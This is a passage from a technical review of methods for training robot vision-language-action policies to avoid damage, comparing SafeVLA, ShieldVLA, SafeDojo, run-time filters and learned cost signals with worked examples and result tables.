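Each task balanced reward and penalty differently. For the cereal box, success earned 1 and the penalty was scaled to a maximum of 1. The water task had a success bonus of 300 and a penalty weight of 1, and the plate task had a penalty weight of 2. At that weight, a drop that takes 100 health points from the plate lowers the reward by 200. If the bonus was again 300, a robot that got the plate to the target but broke it would still earn 100, so it would have a reason to attempt the task, and a gentle placement would earn the full 300.

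### Adjusting the penalty during training

A Lagrange multiplier, λ, is a penalty weight that changes during training. Zhang and colleagues used one to train SafeVLA, alternating between two updates:

θ ← θ − η / (1 + λ) · ∇[ L_R − λ · L_C ]

λ ← λ + α · (J_C − b)

- θ stands for the parameters of the policy network, and η is the size of each step.
- L_R falls when rewarding actions become more likely.
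- L_C falls when costly actions become more likely, so it has a minus sign.
- ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the bracketed quantity rises fastest.
- J_C is the policy's average cumulative cost, and b is the budget.
- α sets how quickly λ reacts.

In SafeVLA, λ starts at 0.001 and α is 0.035. On Safety-ObjNav, the budget is 2.32. If the policy's average cost is 11.6, the first update gives

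λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (11.6 − 2.32) ≈ 0.326

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the total weight constant. The update raises the cost's share of that weight from 0.1% to 25%, and the reward has the rest. If the cost stayed at 11.6 for ten updates, λ would reach 3.25 and the cost's share would be 76%.

The multiplier falls much more slowly than it rises here. Even if the policy stops breaking rules altogether, λ falls by only 0.035 × 2.32 ≈ 0.081 per update, so undoing the first increase takes four updates without a violation. λ also keeps rising until the cost comes down to the budget, so the penalty is highest just as the policy meets the budget. This can push the cost well below the budget before it drifts back up. Tayal and Nambi list this oscillation among the method's known weaknesses.

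Proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy and limits each step by clipping, so a good action stops influencing an update once that update has made it more than 10% likelier. The published formula clips costs in the same way as rewards, even though the aim is to reduce costs. As a result, it stops correcting a costly action that an update has accidentally made 50% likelier, but keeps pushing down one that is already half as likely as before. Subtracting λ times the cost term from the reward term before clipping would avoid this.

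During SafeVLA's training, the average cost usually fell below the budget within about 1 million of the 15 million steps and stayed there. *SafeDojo* (2026) also uses a multiplier instead of a fixed penalty, but it trains vision-language-action models inside a learned model of the world.

### SafeVLA's results

Zhang and colleagues compared their policy with FLaRe and with a reward-shaping version of FLaRe, which subtracted the safety costs from its reward. Both baselines started from the same version of SPOC as Zhang and colleagues' policy and trained for at least as many steps.

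| Task | Measure | FLaRe | Reward shaping | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav | Success | 82.2% | 75.0% | 86.5% |
| | Cost | 12.4 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Safety-PickUp | Success | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| | Cost | 7.1 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Safety-Fetch | Success | 60.5% | 45.0% | 63.7% |
| | Cost | 43.4 | 18.2 | 8.1 |

Reward shaping reduced the cost by about 60% on two tasks but lowered the success rate, and it did not help with picking things up. The multiplier reduced the cost on every task and raised the success rate by an average of 3 percentage points, probably because a robot stuck in a corner cannot finish its task.

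Reward shaping could have done poorly because of one badly chosen penalty, so Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed penalties in their own training method. Those that kept the cost within the budget all achieved less success than the multiplier. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that a changing penalty is better in principle. Once λ settles, it is a fixed penalty too, and its main advantage is that nobody has to repeat the whole training run to find the right value.

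Two variants of the multiplier were less consistent. PID-Lagrangian also responds to how fast the cost is changing, and Augmented-Lagrangian adds an extra penalty for exceeding the budget. On Safety-ObjNav, PID-Lagrangian met the budget of 2.32 with a cost of 1.64, but Augmented-Lagrangian exceeded it with 3.33. On Safety-PickUp, both had at least four times the cost of the standard version.

#### The budget

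The budget of 2.32 is 20% of FLaRe's cost in training. Zhang and colleagues also tried 10% and 50%, or budgets of 1.16 and 5.80. Stricter budgets led to lower costs, and the strictest may have slightly reduced success.

Setting the budget at 20% of a baseline's cost permits some violations by design, and more when the baseline is worse. On Safety-Fetch, FLaRe's cost in the table gives a budget of 8.67, almost four times the budget for Safety-ObjNav. The paper gives two figures for SafeVLA's cost on Safety-Fetch, and SafeVLA met the budget only if the lower one, 8.08, is correct.

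Also, a policy that meets its budget in training can exceed it in other conditions. Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials of the test homes, separately and together. SafeVLA's cost on Safety-ObjNav rose to between 2.49 and 3.21, which was above the budget in all four tests but far below FLaRe's cost in normal conditions.

#### Training without hazards

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training in simple one-room scenes without the situations that their safety rules cover. The resulting policy had a cost of 5.01, up from 1.85 with the original training and slightly higher than with reward shaping. A multiplier responds only to costs that occur in training, so a policy that rarely meets a hazard gets little training signal to avoid it.

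The missing hazards may explain only part of the difference. The policy's success rate also fell, from 86.5% to 64.5%, which suggests that training in one-room scenes prepared it poorly for finding objects in a whole home. A test in full-sized homes without hazards would separate the two effects.

#### Impossible tasks

In another test, unfamiliar goals and instructions made success nearly impossible. FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.68, almost six times its usual cost, mostly because it kept colliding with things. SPOC's average cost was 14.63, and SafeVLA's was 2.20, only 19% above its usual cost. SafeVLA tended to explore cautiously for a while and then largely stop moving, which is sensible when a robot cannot find its target.

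Zhang and colleagues go further and describe SafeVLA's safety as largely decoupled from task success. Their statistics do not establish this, because safety training appears to have weakened the correlation between cost and success without removing it. The correlation is −0.39 for FLaRe, whose costly episodes tend to be failures, and −0.18 for SafeVLA. The p-value for SafeVLA is 0.0136, meaning that if there were no correlation, one at least this strong would appear by chance in about 1.4% of samples. Zhang and colleagues treated the correlation as absent because they required a p-value below 1%, but it would be significant at the more common 5% level.

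### Finding the action that caused the damage

In the earlier example of a SafeVLA rule that covers several steps, the robot pulled a book from a shelf at step 40 but incurred the cost only at step 43, when a glass fell. Training has to attribute that cost to pulling the book.

To estimate how much each action contributes to the cost, the program uses a critic, a second network that predicts how much cost is still to come. At each step, the program computes a prediction error, which is the cost just incurred plus the discounted new prediction, minus the old prediction. An action's estimated contribution is the error at that step plus the errors at later steps, which count for less the later they are. With SafeVLA's settings, each further step multiplies their weight by 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94.

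The table compares an untrained critic, which always predicts 0, with an accurate one that predicts the fall as soon as the book has moved.

| Step | Action | Blame with untrained critic | Blame with accurate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Pulls out the book | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 41 | Moves the arm back | 0.88 | 0 |
| 42 | Moves the arm back | 0.94 | 0 |
| 43 | Turns away as the glass falls | 1.00 | 0 |

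At first, turning away gets the most blame, although it was harmless. Over many episodes, the critic can learn to shift the blame to the right action, but only if it can detect from its inputs that the glass is about to fall. Longer delays make this harder. If the glass fell 50 steps after the robot pulled the book, an untrained critic would assign the pull a blame of only 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues apply the cost at the last step because a handwritten rule for dividing blame among the steps might introduce bias. They leave better methods to future work. One easy option is to give the critic the simulator's full state, including the forces on the glass, since only the policy has to work from camera images after training.

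Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, describe a similar problem in simulated driving. The simulator assigns a cost to a collision only once it has begun, and the multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded the budget. They consider both too late at racing speeds. The delayed cost does make it harder to identify the action responsible, but the multiplier's delay matters less for the finished policy, because the multiplier changes between rounds of training and has no role while the car is driving.

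They added a warning signal from an image model, and the rate of catastrophic failures in one test fell from 41% to 26%. A later paper, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), found no evidence that the signal predicted collisions and only a negligible effect of the signal on the multiplier.

### Removing damage from demonstrations

A cost can also improve a policy that learns by copying people. Balaji and colleagues recorded 60 or 90 demonstrations for each of five tasks, with people steering the simulated robot. In half of the recordings, the operator could see a live health bar for each object. They then used the damage data to filter the demonstrations in two ways:

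- by episode: discard a whole demonstration if any object's health falls below 95;
- by time step: discard a step if the next 8 steps do more than a set amount of damage.

A policy trained to imitate all the demonstrations for wiping a countertop completed the task every time, but did so safely in only 35% of episodes. Both kinds of filtering substantially raised the rate of safe success across the five tasks, as did training only on the recordings with health bars.

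Filtering by episode discards many good movements along with the bad ones. Filtering by time step keeps more data but can miss the cause of delayed damage. If the robot approaches an egg carelessly and crushes it 20 steps later, the filter removes the squeeze but keeps the approach. Neither method can teach a safe technique that is missing from the demonstrations.

Balaji and colleagues also tested policies for shelving and pouring on a real arm, with 10 trials per task. The policy trained on filtered episodes completed 65% of trials safely, compared with 5% for one trained on recordings made without health bars. Filtering accounts for only part of the difference, because the filtered set also included recordings made with health bars and so contained more careful demonstrations even before filtering.

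### Ending the episode

If a violation has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, each episode's total cost is either 0 or 1. Without discounting, the average total cost is then exactly the probability that an episode contains a violation. If episodes continued after a violation, the average would be only an upper limit on that probability.

Termination also acts as a penalty, because the robot loses the reward it could still have earned. The size of this penalty depends on the task reward, and if the remaining rewards are negative, termination benefits the robot instead. In Balaji and colleagues' water task, the reward at each step is the negative of the robot's distance from the goal. If the robot is stuck half a metre away with 100 steps left and the discount factor is 0.99, continuing would give it a return of about −32. It would get a higher return by breaking something if that ended the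 episode without any further penalty.

Balaji and colleagues avoid this by adding a large penalty when the health of any object reaches zero and the episode ends. A robot trained with such a penalty can also learn to avoid contact, as Huang and colleagues' robot hand did.

Ending the episode suits damage that makes the rest of the task pointless, such as a smashed plate. It is a poor choice for small harms such as a scuffed wall, because the robot would get no practice at the rest of the task. Because the episode ends at the first accident, a robot that would knock over five glasses in a row also gets the same cost as one that would knock over a single glass.

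### Switching objectives near danger

Tayal and Nambi designed ShieldVLA to avoid a constant trade-off between reward and cost. In safe situations, the policy trains only for the task. When danger is close, it trains only for safety. This requires a way of judging whether the robot can still avoid a violation, which they take from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the method from control theory that Jiang and colleagues applied to cars:

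V(s) = max over π of min over t of γᵗ ℓ(sₜ)

Here ℓ is the safety margin, which is negative when the robot breaks a limit. V is the lowest margin the robot reaches at any future time under the policy that keeps this lowest margin as high as possible. The gripper that is 5 cm from a vase and needs 10 cm to stop has a positive margin, but its V is negative because no policy can prevent the collision.

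#### How far ahead the critic can detect danger

ShieldVLA estimates this value with a safety critic, Q. The critic learns from the following equation, in which s′ is the next state and a′ the next action:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min{ ℓ(s), E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ] }

The equation does not quite match the definition of V. If a robot keeps a margin of 10 cm forever, the definition gives a value of 0, because γᵗ shrinks towards zero, while the equation gives 10. The equation is more useful because the method depends on telling positive values from negative ones.

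With discounting, a value of at least 0 does not always mean the robot can stay safe indefinitely, although Tayal and Nambi write that it does. Suppose the margin is 10 cm now, and in n steps the robot will unavoidably break its limit by 1 cm. If the margin stays at 10 cm until then, the equation gives a value of 10 − 11γⁿ, which is positive when n is large enough.

| Steps until the violation | Value with γ = 0.99 | Value with γ = 0.95 |
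|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.89 | −0.45 |
| 2 | −0.78 | 0.07 |
| 9 | −0.05 | 3.07 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 3.41 |

ShieldVLA uses a discount factor of 0.99 in four of its five environments, so a state counts as safe if it is 10 or more steps before the violation. In the fifth it uses 0.95, which reduces that threshold to 2 steps. A margin that shrinks gradually gives earlier warning. The equation also averages over possible next states, so a large chance of safety can outweigh a small chance of a serious violation.

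#### The gate

The critic controls which objective the policy trains on:

L = ζ · L_reward + β · (1 − ζ) · L_safety

The gate, ζ, is 1 if the critic's value for the policy's average action exceeds a threshold δ, and 0 otherwise. L_reward is the ordinary training loss for the task. L_safety is −Q, so reducing it moves the policy towards actions that the critic rates as safer. After training, the policy runs without the critic or the gate.

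ShieldVLA still has something like a multiplier, a factor β that rises when the average cost exceeds a budget and falls when it does not. This factor has an effect only when the gate has switched to safety, and it did not reliably enforce the budget. The final cost was 6.9 with TurtleBot-Nav, where the budget was 3, and 3.5 with Franka-Reach, where the budget was 2.

The results also depend on the threshold δ. In Dubins-VL, a simple driving task, raising δ from 0 to 0.05 reduced the cost from 4.24 to 0.82 and increased safe success from 42% to 46%. At 0.15, the cost was 0.08 and safe success was 41%. Tayal and Nambi used thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2 for different environments. They acknowledge that δ effectively has to be tuned by hand where unsafe events are very rare, because the critic learns where danger begins only in situations the policy visits.

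#### ShieldVLA compared with SafeVLA

Tayal and Nambi tested both methods in five simulated environments, with 200 episodes in each. Three were Dubins-VL and the two Safety-CHORES tasks. The others were TurtleBot-Nav, in which a wheeled robot drives to a coloured ball, and Franka-Reach, in which an arm reaches past a cylinder. An episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation. ShieldVLA takes its margins from a model that scores camera images.

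| Environment | Safe success, SafeVLA | Safe success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 | 51% |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 | 53% |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 | 21% |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 | 39% |
| Franka-Reach | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 | 74% |

ShieldVLA reduced cost and increased safe success in every environment, though the size of the cost reduction is less certain. Tayal and Nambi report an average reduction of 57%, but the five reductions in the table average 47%, and the reduction in total cost is 55%. The reported gain of 13 percentage points in safe success matches the table.

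The smallest reduction, on Safety-CHORES Nav, is also the least certain. ShieldVLA's cost there was 0.38 lower than SafeVLA's single figure, but it had a standard deviation of 0.23 over three training runs. The evidence for ShieldVLA is much stronger on Franka-Reach, where the difference is 9.9 and the standard deviation is 0.74.

Zhang and colleagues reported that SafeVLA completed 86.5% of Safety-ObjNav episodes. Tayal and Nambi, who used the stricter definition of success, found 59% safe success on essentially the same task. If the two tests are comparable, about a third of SafeVLA's successful episodes included at least one violation.

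#### Testing the gate

To find out whether the gate itself helps, Tayal and Nambi replaced it with a penalty based on the same critic. They ran this test only on TurtleBot-Nav.

| Method | Safe success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 34% | 14.6 |
| Penalty based on ShieldVLA's critic | 33% | 7.8 |
| ShieldVLA's gate | 54% | 6.9 |

They credit the gate for ShieldVLA's advantage, and the table supports this for safe success. The critic and its training signal seem to matter more for cost, because the penalty version already achieves 88% of the reduction from SafeVLA to ShieldVLA.

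The comparison is also narrower than it sounds, because neither version penalizes the robot in clearly safe situations. The penalty, λ · max(0, −Q), is zero whenever the critic's value Q is positive. With this environment's threshold of 0.1, the two versions differ as follows.

| Critic's value | Training with the gate | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Reward only | Reward only |
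| 0.05 | Safety only | Reward only |
| −0.3 | Safety only | Reward and penalty |

The test therefore shows the combined benefit of reacting slightly earlier and ignoring the task reward when in danger. It does not check whether a penalty in safe situations makes a policy too cautious, which is the main argument for gating.

### Correcting actions at run time

Another approach leaves the policy as it is and corrects its actions while the robot works. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, add a filter called AEGIS to existing vision-language-action models. An image model names the obstacle most likely to be in the way, and depth cameras locate it. The filter encloses the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids and computes the distance h between them. It then chooses the action closest to the policy's own that satisfies

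rate of change of h ≥ −10h

The gripper may approach the obstacle at up to 50 cm/s when it is 5 cm away, but at no more than 10 cm/s when it is 1 cm away. If the policy commands 80 cm/s towards the obstacle at 5 cm, the filter reduces that to 50 cm/s and leaves sideways movement unchanged. The gripper slows down as it gets closer and, in theory, never touches the obstacle.

Hu and colleagues tested the filter in 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles. With the robot's full range of movement, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17% to 69%, and task success rose from 58% to 68%. Most of the remaining collisions happened because the system misidentified or misjudged the obstacle, or because another part of the arm hit it, since the filter protects only the gripper. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54% to 46%. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can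 take the robot into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, from which it may fail to recover.

*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small second policy to correct the movements planned by the original model, which does not change. The second policy receives the planned movement, the robot's position and the locations of obstacles. It is trained with a reward for completing the task, a reward for staying near the planned path and a fixed penalty for collisions.

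They compared VLA-Stem with their own version of the VLSA filter, which also protected parts of the arm. When the robot had to pick up a cube among fixed obstacles, both methods collided in about 23% of episodes. But VLA-Stem completed the task without a collision in 52% of episodes, compared with 15% for the filter, whose small corrections often spoiled the grasp. With moving obstacles, some of the filter's episodes were free of collisions only because the robot had failed before it reached the obstacle.

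A policy can have a low collision rate and still fail at its task. In an ablation without the original model's planned path, VLA-Stem collided with moving obstacles in only 1.6% of episodes, but it never completed the task.

On a real arm, with 15 trials for each task and obstacle type, VLA-Stem reduced collision rates from 73–100% to 20–40% and raised success rates from 0–20% to 47–60%. The system located obstacles using printed markers, which a household robot would not have. Both methods also address only collisions. To keep a robot from crushing an egg, a filter would need values for the grip force and shell strength while the robot is holding the egg, whereas a cost used in training needs them only in the simulator.

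## Costs learned from images, labels and predicted outcomes

A robot in a real kitchen can't compute most of the costs described so far. The fragile-collection rule in Safety-CHORES needs the position of every movable object, the critical-point rule requires pushing each object and then restoring the scene, and DamageSim needs the contact forces on every part of an object. The robot has camera images, the positions of its own joints and perhaps the current in its gripper's motor. It also needs some way to recognise which objects are fragile. *SafeDojo* notes that methods based on exact geometry need precise models and camera calibration, which are impractical outside controlled settings. The alternative is to learn the cost from data people can record without a simulator, such as images, verdicts on whole episodes and careful demonstrations.

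### Scoring camera images

ShieldVLA's safety critic learns from a margin at every step. Tayal and Nambi obtain this margin from Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that answers questions about images. They need only one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

1. Run a policy and save the camera frames.
2. Ask the model several questions about each frame. It answers each one with a score from 0 to 1, and the prompt describes what particular scores mean.
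3. Multiply each score vₖ by a hand-set weight wₖ and add up the results: ρ = Σₖ wₖvₖ.
4. Copy each episode's label to all of its frames and fit a logistic curve, P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aρ + b)), which has two adjustable numbers, a and b.
5. Use −(aρ + b) as the safety margin.

The table applies this to two frames from TurtleBot-Nav, in which a wheeled robot drives towards a cylinder. The weights come from the paper, but the scores are invented.

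| Question | Weight | Score, further away | Points | Score, closer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Is it on the robot's course? | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Is the robot touching it, or about to? | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Could part of an obstacle be out of view? | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How little room is left to get past? | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
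| Total | 19 | | 7.8 | | 13.8 |

If the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −5, the first frame has a margin of −(3.9 − 5) = 1.1 and counts as safe. The second has a margin of −(6.9 − 5) = −1.9, so its cost is 1.9.

The fit gives safe and unsafe frames equal total weight, so a margin of 0 means that a frame is equally typical of both groups. The margins do not measure distance. The threshold at which ShieldVLA's gate switches from task to safety is in the same units as the margins, so its meaning changes with every new fit. Tayal and Nambi expect a real robot to need both a new calibration and a new threshold.

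Copying the episode's label to every frame makes the fit less sharp. If 80% of the frames in unsafe episodes look as harmless as those in safe episodes, a harmless frame has a 44% chance of being labeled unsafe, and its margin is only about 0.2. The fit also can't correct a badly chosen weight, because it adjusts only a and b. The questions about closeness and contact both get the top score when an obstacle dominates the frame, so this alone can contribute 10 of the 19 points.

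Asking several questions still has advantages over asking for one overall rating. The descriptions make the model's ratings more consistent from scene to scene, and when the total is wrong, a designer can find the question that caused the error and rewrite it.

The prompt for Safety-CHORES is less convincing. It covers the five kinds of hazard in SafeVLA's rules, with weights from 2 for blind spots to 5 for dangerous equipment and critical points. But it starts with the statement that the simulator has detected a collision or violation, which is false for most frames. The blind-spot question is about an object that the robot saw earlier and can no longer see, which a single frame can't show.

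### Small scoring models and rare events

Tayal and Nambi tested the scores on 160 selected TurtleBot-Nav frames taken before any contact. They measured how often the scores ranked an unsafe frame as more dangerous than a safe one. Random guessing would do this half the time. They also tried two extra questions, about the obstacle's edge and its overlap with the robot. A larger model had proposed these after seeing pairs of frames that the original questions ranked wrongly.

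| Scoring model | Five questions | Seven questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.512 | 0.608 |

The 2B model gave all five questions about a frame the same score, so they provided no more information than one. The 8B model answered them separately but was barely better than guessing until it had the extra questions. Tayal and Nambi conclude that models below 8 billion parameters are too small for the job.

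Model size seems to matter less for the trained policies than it did in the 160-frame test. With the 2B model's scores, the robot reached its goal safely in 56% of episodes at a cost of 7.59. With the 8B model's scores, it did so in 54% at a cost of 6.90. This may be because the policy learned mostly from easier frames than those in the test.

When accidents are rare, the critic has little to learn from. Calibration is also harder, because the logistic fit needs unsafe episodes as well as safe ones. For TurtleBot-Nav, the calibration used 256 episodes from a policy with a violation rate of about 41%. If only 1% of episodes were unsafe, 256 episodes would include two or three unsafe ones.

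### Is a detailed score better than a collision signal?

Tayal and Nambi also trained ShieldVLA with a much simpler margin, +1 when the robot was safe and −5 when it collided. The critic and the gate stayed the same.

| Environment | Safe success, collision signal | Safe success, image scores | Cost, collision signal | Cost, image scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | 31% | 54% | 2.80 | 6.90 |
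| Safety-CHORES Nav | 65% | 68% | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 60% | 49% | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | 25% | 45% | 1.20 | 3.50 |

The paper's table shows a large drop in task performance with the collision signal in only two environments, TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach, although the paper says the signal "collapses task performance on three of four environments". In those two, the robot reached its goal safely much less often, but the cost fell by about 60%. On Fetch, the robot succeeded safely more often with the collision signal, but the cost was higher. On Safety-CHORES Nav, the differences are no larger than the variation between ShieldVLA's training runs. The image scores therefore offer a different trade-off between cost and success, and someone who cares mainly about collisions might prefer the simpler collision signal.

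Tayal and Nambi suggest that the collision signal makes the gate switch to safety too early because it doesn't indicate how close a collision is. The values chosen for the signal probably matter too. If the policy is heading for a collision in n steps, the critic's equation gives a value of 1 − 6γⁿ. With TurtleBot-Nav's discount factor of 0.95 and threshold of 0.1, the gate switches to safety up to 36 steps before the collision, in training episodes of at most 100 steps. If a collision had a margin of −1 instead of −5, the maximum would be 15 steps. A fair test of the signal would have tried several values.

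The best argument for the image scores is that they need much less information than the collision signal, which requires a reliable contact reading at every step. Simulators provide that reading, but many robots don't. In Dubins-VL, the simple driving task, the true distance to the obstacle was available, so Tayal and Nambi also trained with it. This gave 38% safe success at a cost of 1.13, compared with 32% and 1.30 for the image scores, so the loss from using images was fairly small in this task.

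### Predicting collisions in an imagined video

ShieldVLA still uses a simulator for training. *SafeDojo* replaces the simulator during policy training with a video model that predicts what the robot's camera would see.

1. The policy proposes the next eight actions.
2. The video model, a version of Wan 2.2 with 14 billion parameters, generates eight future frames.
3. An image classifier estimates from each predicted frame whether the task is complete.
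4. A small network estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the eight steps. It uses the video model's internal summary of the scene before the actions, together with the actions themselves.
5. After repeating this for a whole attempt, the program compares 16 attempts from the same starting image. It favours those with more reward and less cost than the group's average, and a Lagrange multiplier sets the balance.

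The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities, with a budget of 0.2, so a short collision can still raise the cost of a long attempt noticeably. If the probability is 0.9 for four steps and 0.02 for the other 236, the plain average is 0.03, but the cost is 0.24, which exceeds the budget. A three-step collision at the same probabilities has a cost of 0.19 and stays within the budget. Contact for 100 steps has the same cost as contact for 16.

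The collision network learns from episodes in a simulator that recorded every contact. For each group of four tasks, the training data contained 750 episodes with a collision and 750 without. Adapting the system to a real robot required another 50 demonstrations per task, none with a collision. For comparison, SafeVLA's method produced 4,282 unsafe episodes, also all simulated, while training on one group of tasks.

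The tests used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects around obstacles. The table gives averages over 16 tasks in which the obstacle is near the target object, as it was in training. WMPO also trains inside a learned world model but has no safety cost. The last column is calculated from the paper's results for individual tasks.

| Method | Task success | Safe success | Episodes without a collision |
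|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| AEGIS filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 64.4% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |

SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA in safe success comes mostly from completing more tasks, because the two avoided collisions about equally often. When the obstacle stood further along the robot's path, a layout absent from training, their safe success rates were 49.6% and 49.5%. In this layout, SafeDojo avoided collisions in 73.8% of episodes, compared with 75.9% for SafeVLA.

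The real-robot results are more impressive. In 50 trials across five tasks with a box in the way, SafeDojo succeeded in 76% and succeeded without touching the box in 70%. SafeVLA's rates were 40% and 36%. WoVR, which also uses a world model but has no safety cost, succeeded in 66% but safely in only 22%, so two thirds of its successes involved hitting the box. With ten trials per task, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference in safe success is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

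The collision network ranked steps with contact above steps without it 91–97% of the time on data not used in training. It was least accurate on the longest tasks, where errors in the predicted video have longer to build up. A policy can still hit things when its predicted cost is within budget. At one selected point in training, the average predicted cost was 0.10, half the budget, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't show that the deployed policy meets a safety limit.

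The multiplier still needed tuning. On one task, safe success was 38% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. The starting value probably mattered this much because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. Like CoFreeVLA's collision rate, the labels don't record how hard the contact was.

### Labels on whole episodes

People can also judge safety directly. Someone who watches a robot clear a table can easily say whether the episode was acceptable, but labelling each of its 600 steps would be tedious. With only one label for the whole episode, it is hard to work out which steps led to the verdict.

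Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, split episodes into segments and give every step its segment's label, safe or unsafe. A step gets a cost of 1 if similar steps appear more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. With enough data, this method finds the unsafe steps, but it also penalizes harmless ones. For example, a robot might drive up to a table in every episode, with 60% of episodes ending in a broken glass. If each episode is one segment, driving up to the table also gets a cost of 1, and a policy trained on this cost may learn to stay away from tables.

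Shorter segments reduce the problem but require more labels. For tasks with small obstacles, Chirra and colleagues had to use single-step segments. A program generated all the labels from the simulator's true cost.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) instead trains a network to give each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that a person would accept the episode, and training adjusts the factors until the products match the labels. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor. In this invented example, the robot breaks a glass at step 4.

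| Step | Factor | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole episode | 0.093 | 2.37 |

Driving up to the table can now keep a factor near 1, because it also happens in accepted episodes and does little to predict a rejection. The designer can also set the budget from a target acceptance rate. If people should accept at least 90% of episodes, the budget is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. When the average cost is within this budget, the predicted acceptance rate is at least 90% and often much higher. Whether people actually accept that many episodes depends on how accurate the network's predictions are.

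The method treats every violation as permanent. This is correct for a broken glass but not for a chair that the robot moves and later puts back.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated driving, walking and flying tasks. The average true cost stayed below the limit of 25 on all of them, although the network was never given the cost or the limit. This took about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled episodes per task. With 1,000 episodes, the average costs still met the limit, but the rewards were mostly lower. At 20 seconds per episode, a person would need five to six hours to label 1,000 episodes.

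Nearly all of these labels also came from a program. In one small study, a person labelled 100 episodes per training run according to whether a simulated robot fell over, and TraCeS avoided falls more often than two other methods. None of the tasks involved handling objects. An accept-or-reject label also doesn't show how severe the harm was, so a chipped cup and a kitchen fire both count as one rejection.

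### Learning limits from careful demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints from the behaviour of someone who obeys them. Suppose a person guides a robot's gripper from a cup to a tray along an 80 cm path, although the straight path is 50 cm. If shorter paths are better and the person is competent, something on the straight path must be off limits.

A demonstration doesn't show which constraint the person was obeying. The gripper may have to stay away from a wine glass, avoid carrying liquid over a laptop, or keep out of half the table because it belongs to someone else. A constraint that forbids everything the person didn't do would also fit the demonstration perfectly. More demonstrations rule out some of the possible constraints, but Peng and Billard (2024) note in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints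 Functions from Expert Demonstrations* that infinitely many always remain.

Their method chooses among them by distance:

1. Train a policy for the task under the limits learned so far.
2. Keep the attempts that earn more reward than the demonstration, since these probably broke a limit.
3. In those attempts, mark the states that are far from every demonstrated state as forbidden.
4. Train a classifier to separate forbidden states from demonstrated ones, and repeat.

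With ten demonstrations of a simulated arm reaching past tall cylinders, the classifier found 94% of the forbidden space, but only 48% of the space it marked was actually forbidden. It mostly erred by marking safe space as forbidden, and the resulting policy entered forbidden space in only 0.5% of steps. The balance between missing forbidden space and marking too much depends on what counts as "far", which the designer sets by hand.

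Demonstrators may also take a longer path for reasons unrelated to safety. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies competent people whose control device prevents them from moving the robot efficiently. A person whose joystick moves the arm along one axis at a time will trace two sides of a rectangle, and a method that treats untaken shortcuts as forbidden would mark the diagonal as dangerous.

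Some recent methods for robot arms are designed to get more information from each demonstration. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) have the program choose the start and goal of the next demonstration based on its current estimate of the limits. For a seven-joint arm, this located obstacles more accurately than choosing them at random. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) simulates random movements and treats any that perform better than the demonstration as violations, because the expert would otherwise have used them.

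Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, remove the need for an exact model of the robot. They learn how it moves from the safe demonstrations alone and use this learned model in two ways. First, they check whether a small change to a demonstrated movement would have earned more reward. If so, the demonstrator was probably at a limit. Second, they generate higher-reward movements near the demonstrations and use them as examples of forbidden behaviour, so nobody has to carry them out. In simulation, this led to safer policies than earlier methods that learn from fixed data, even though those methods could also use recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour.

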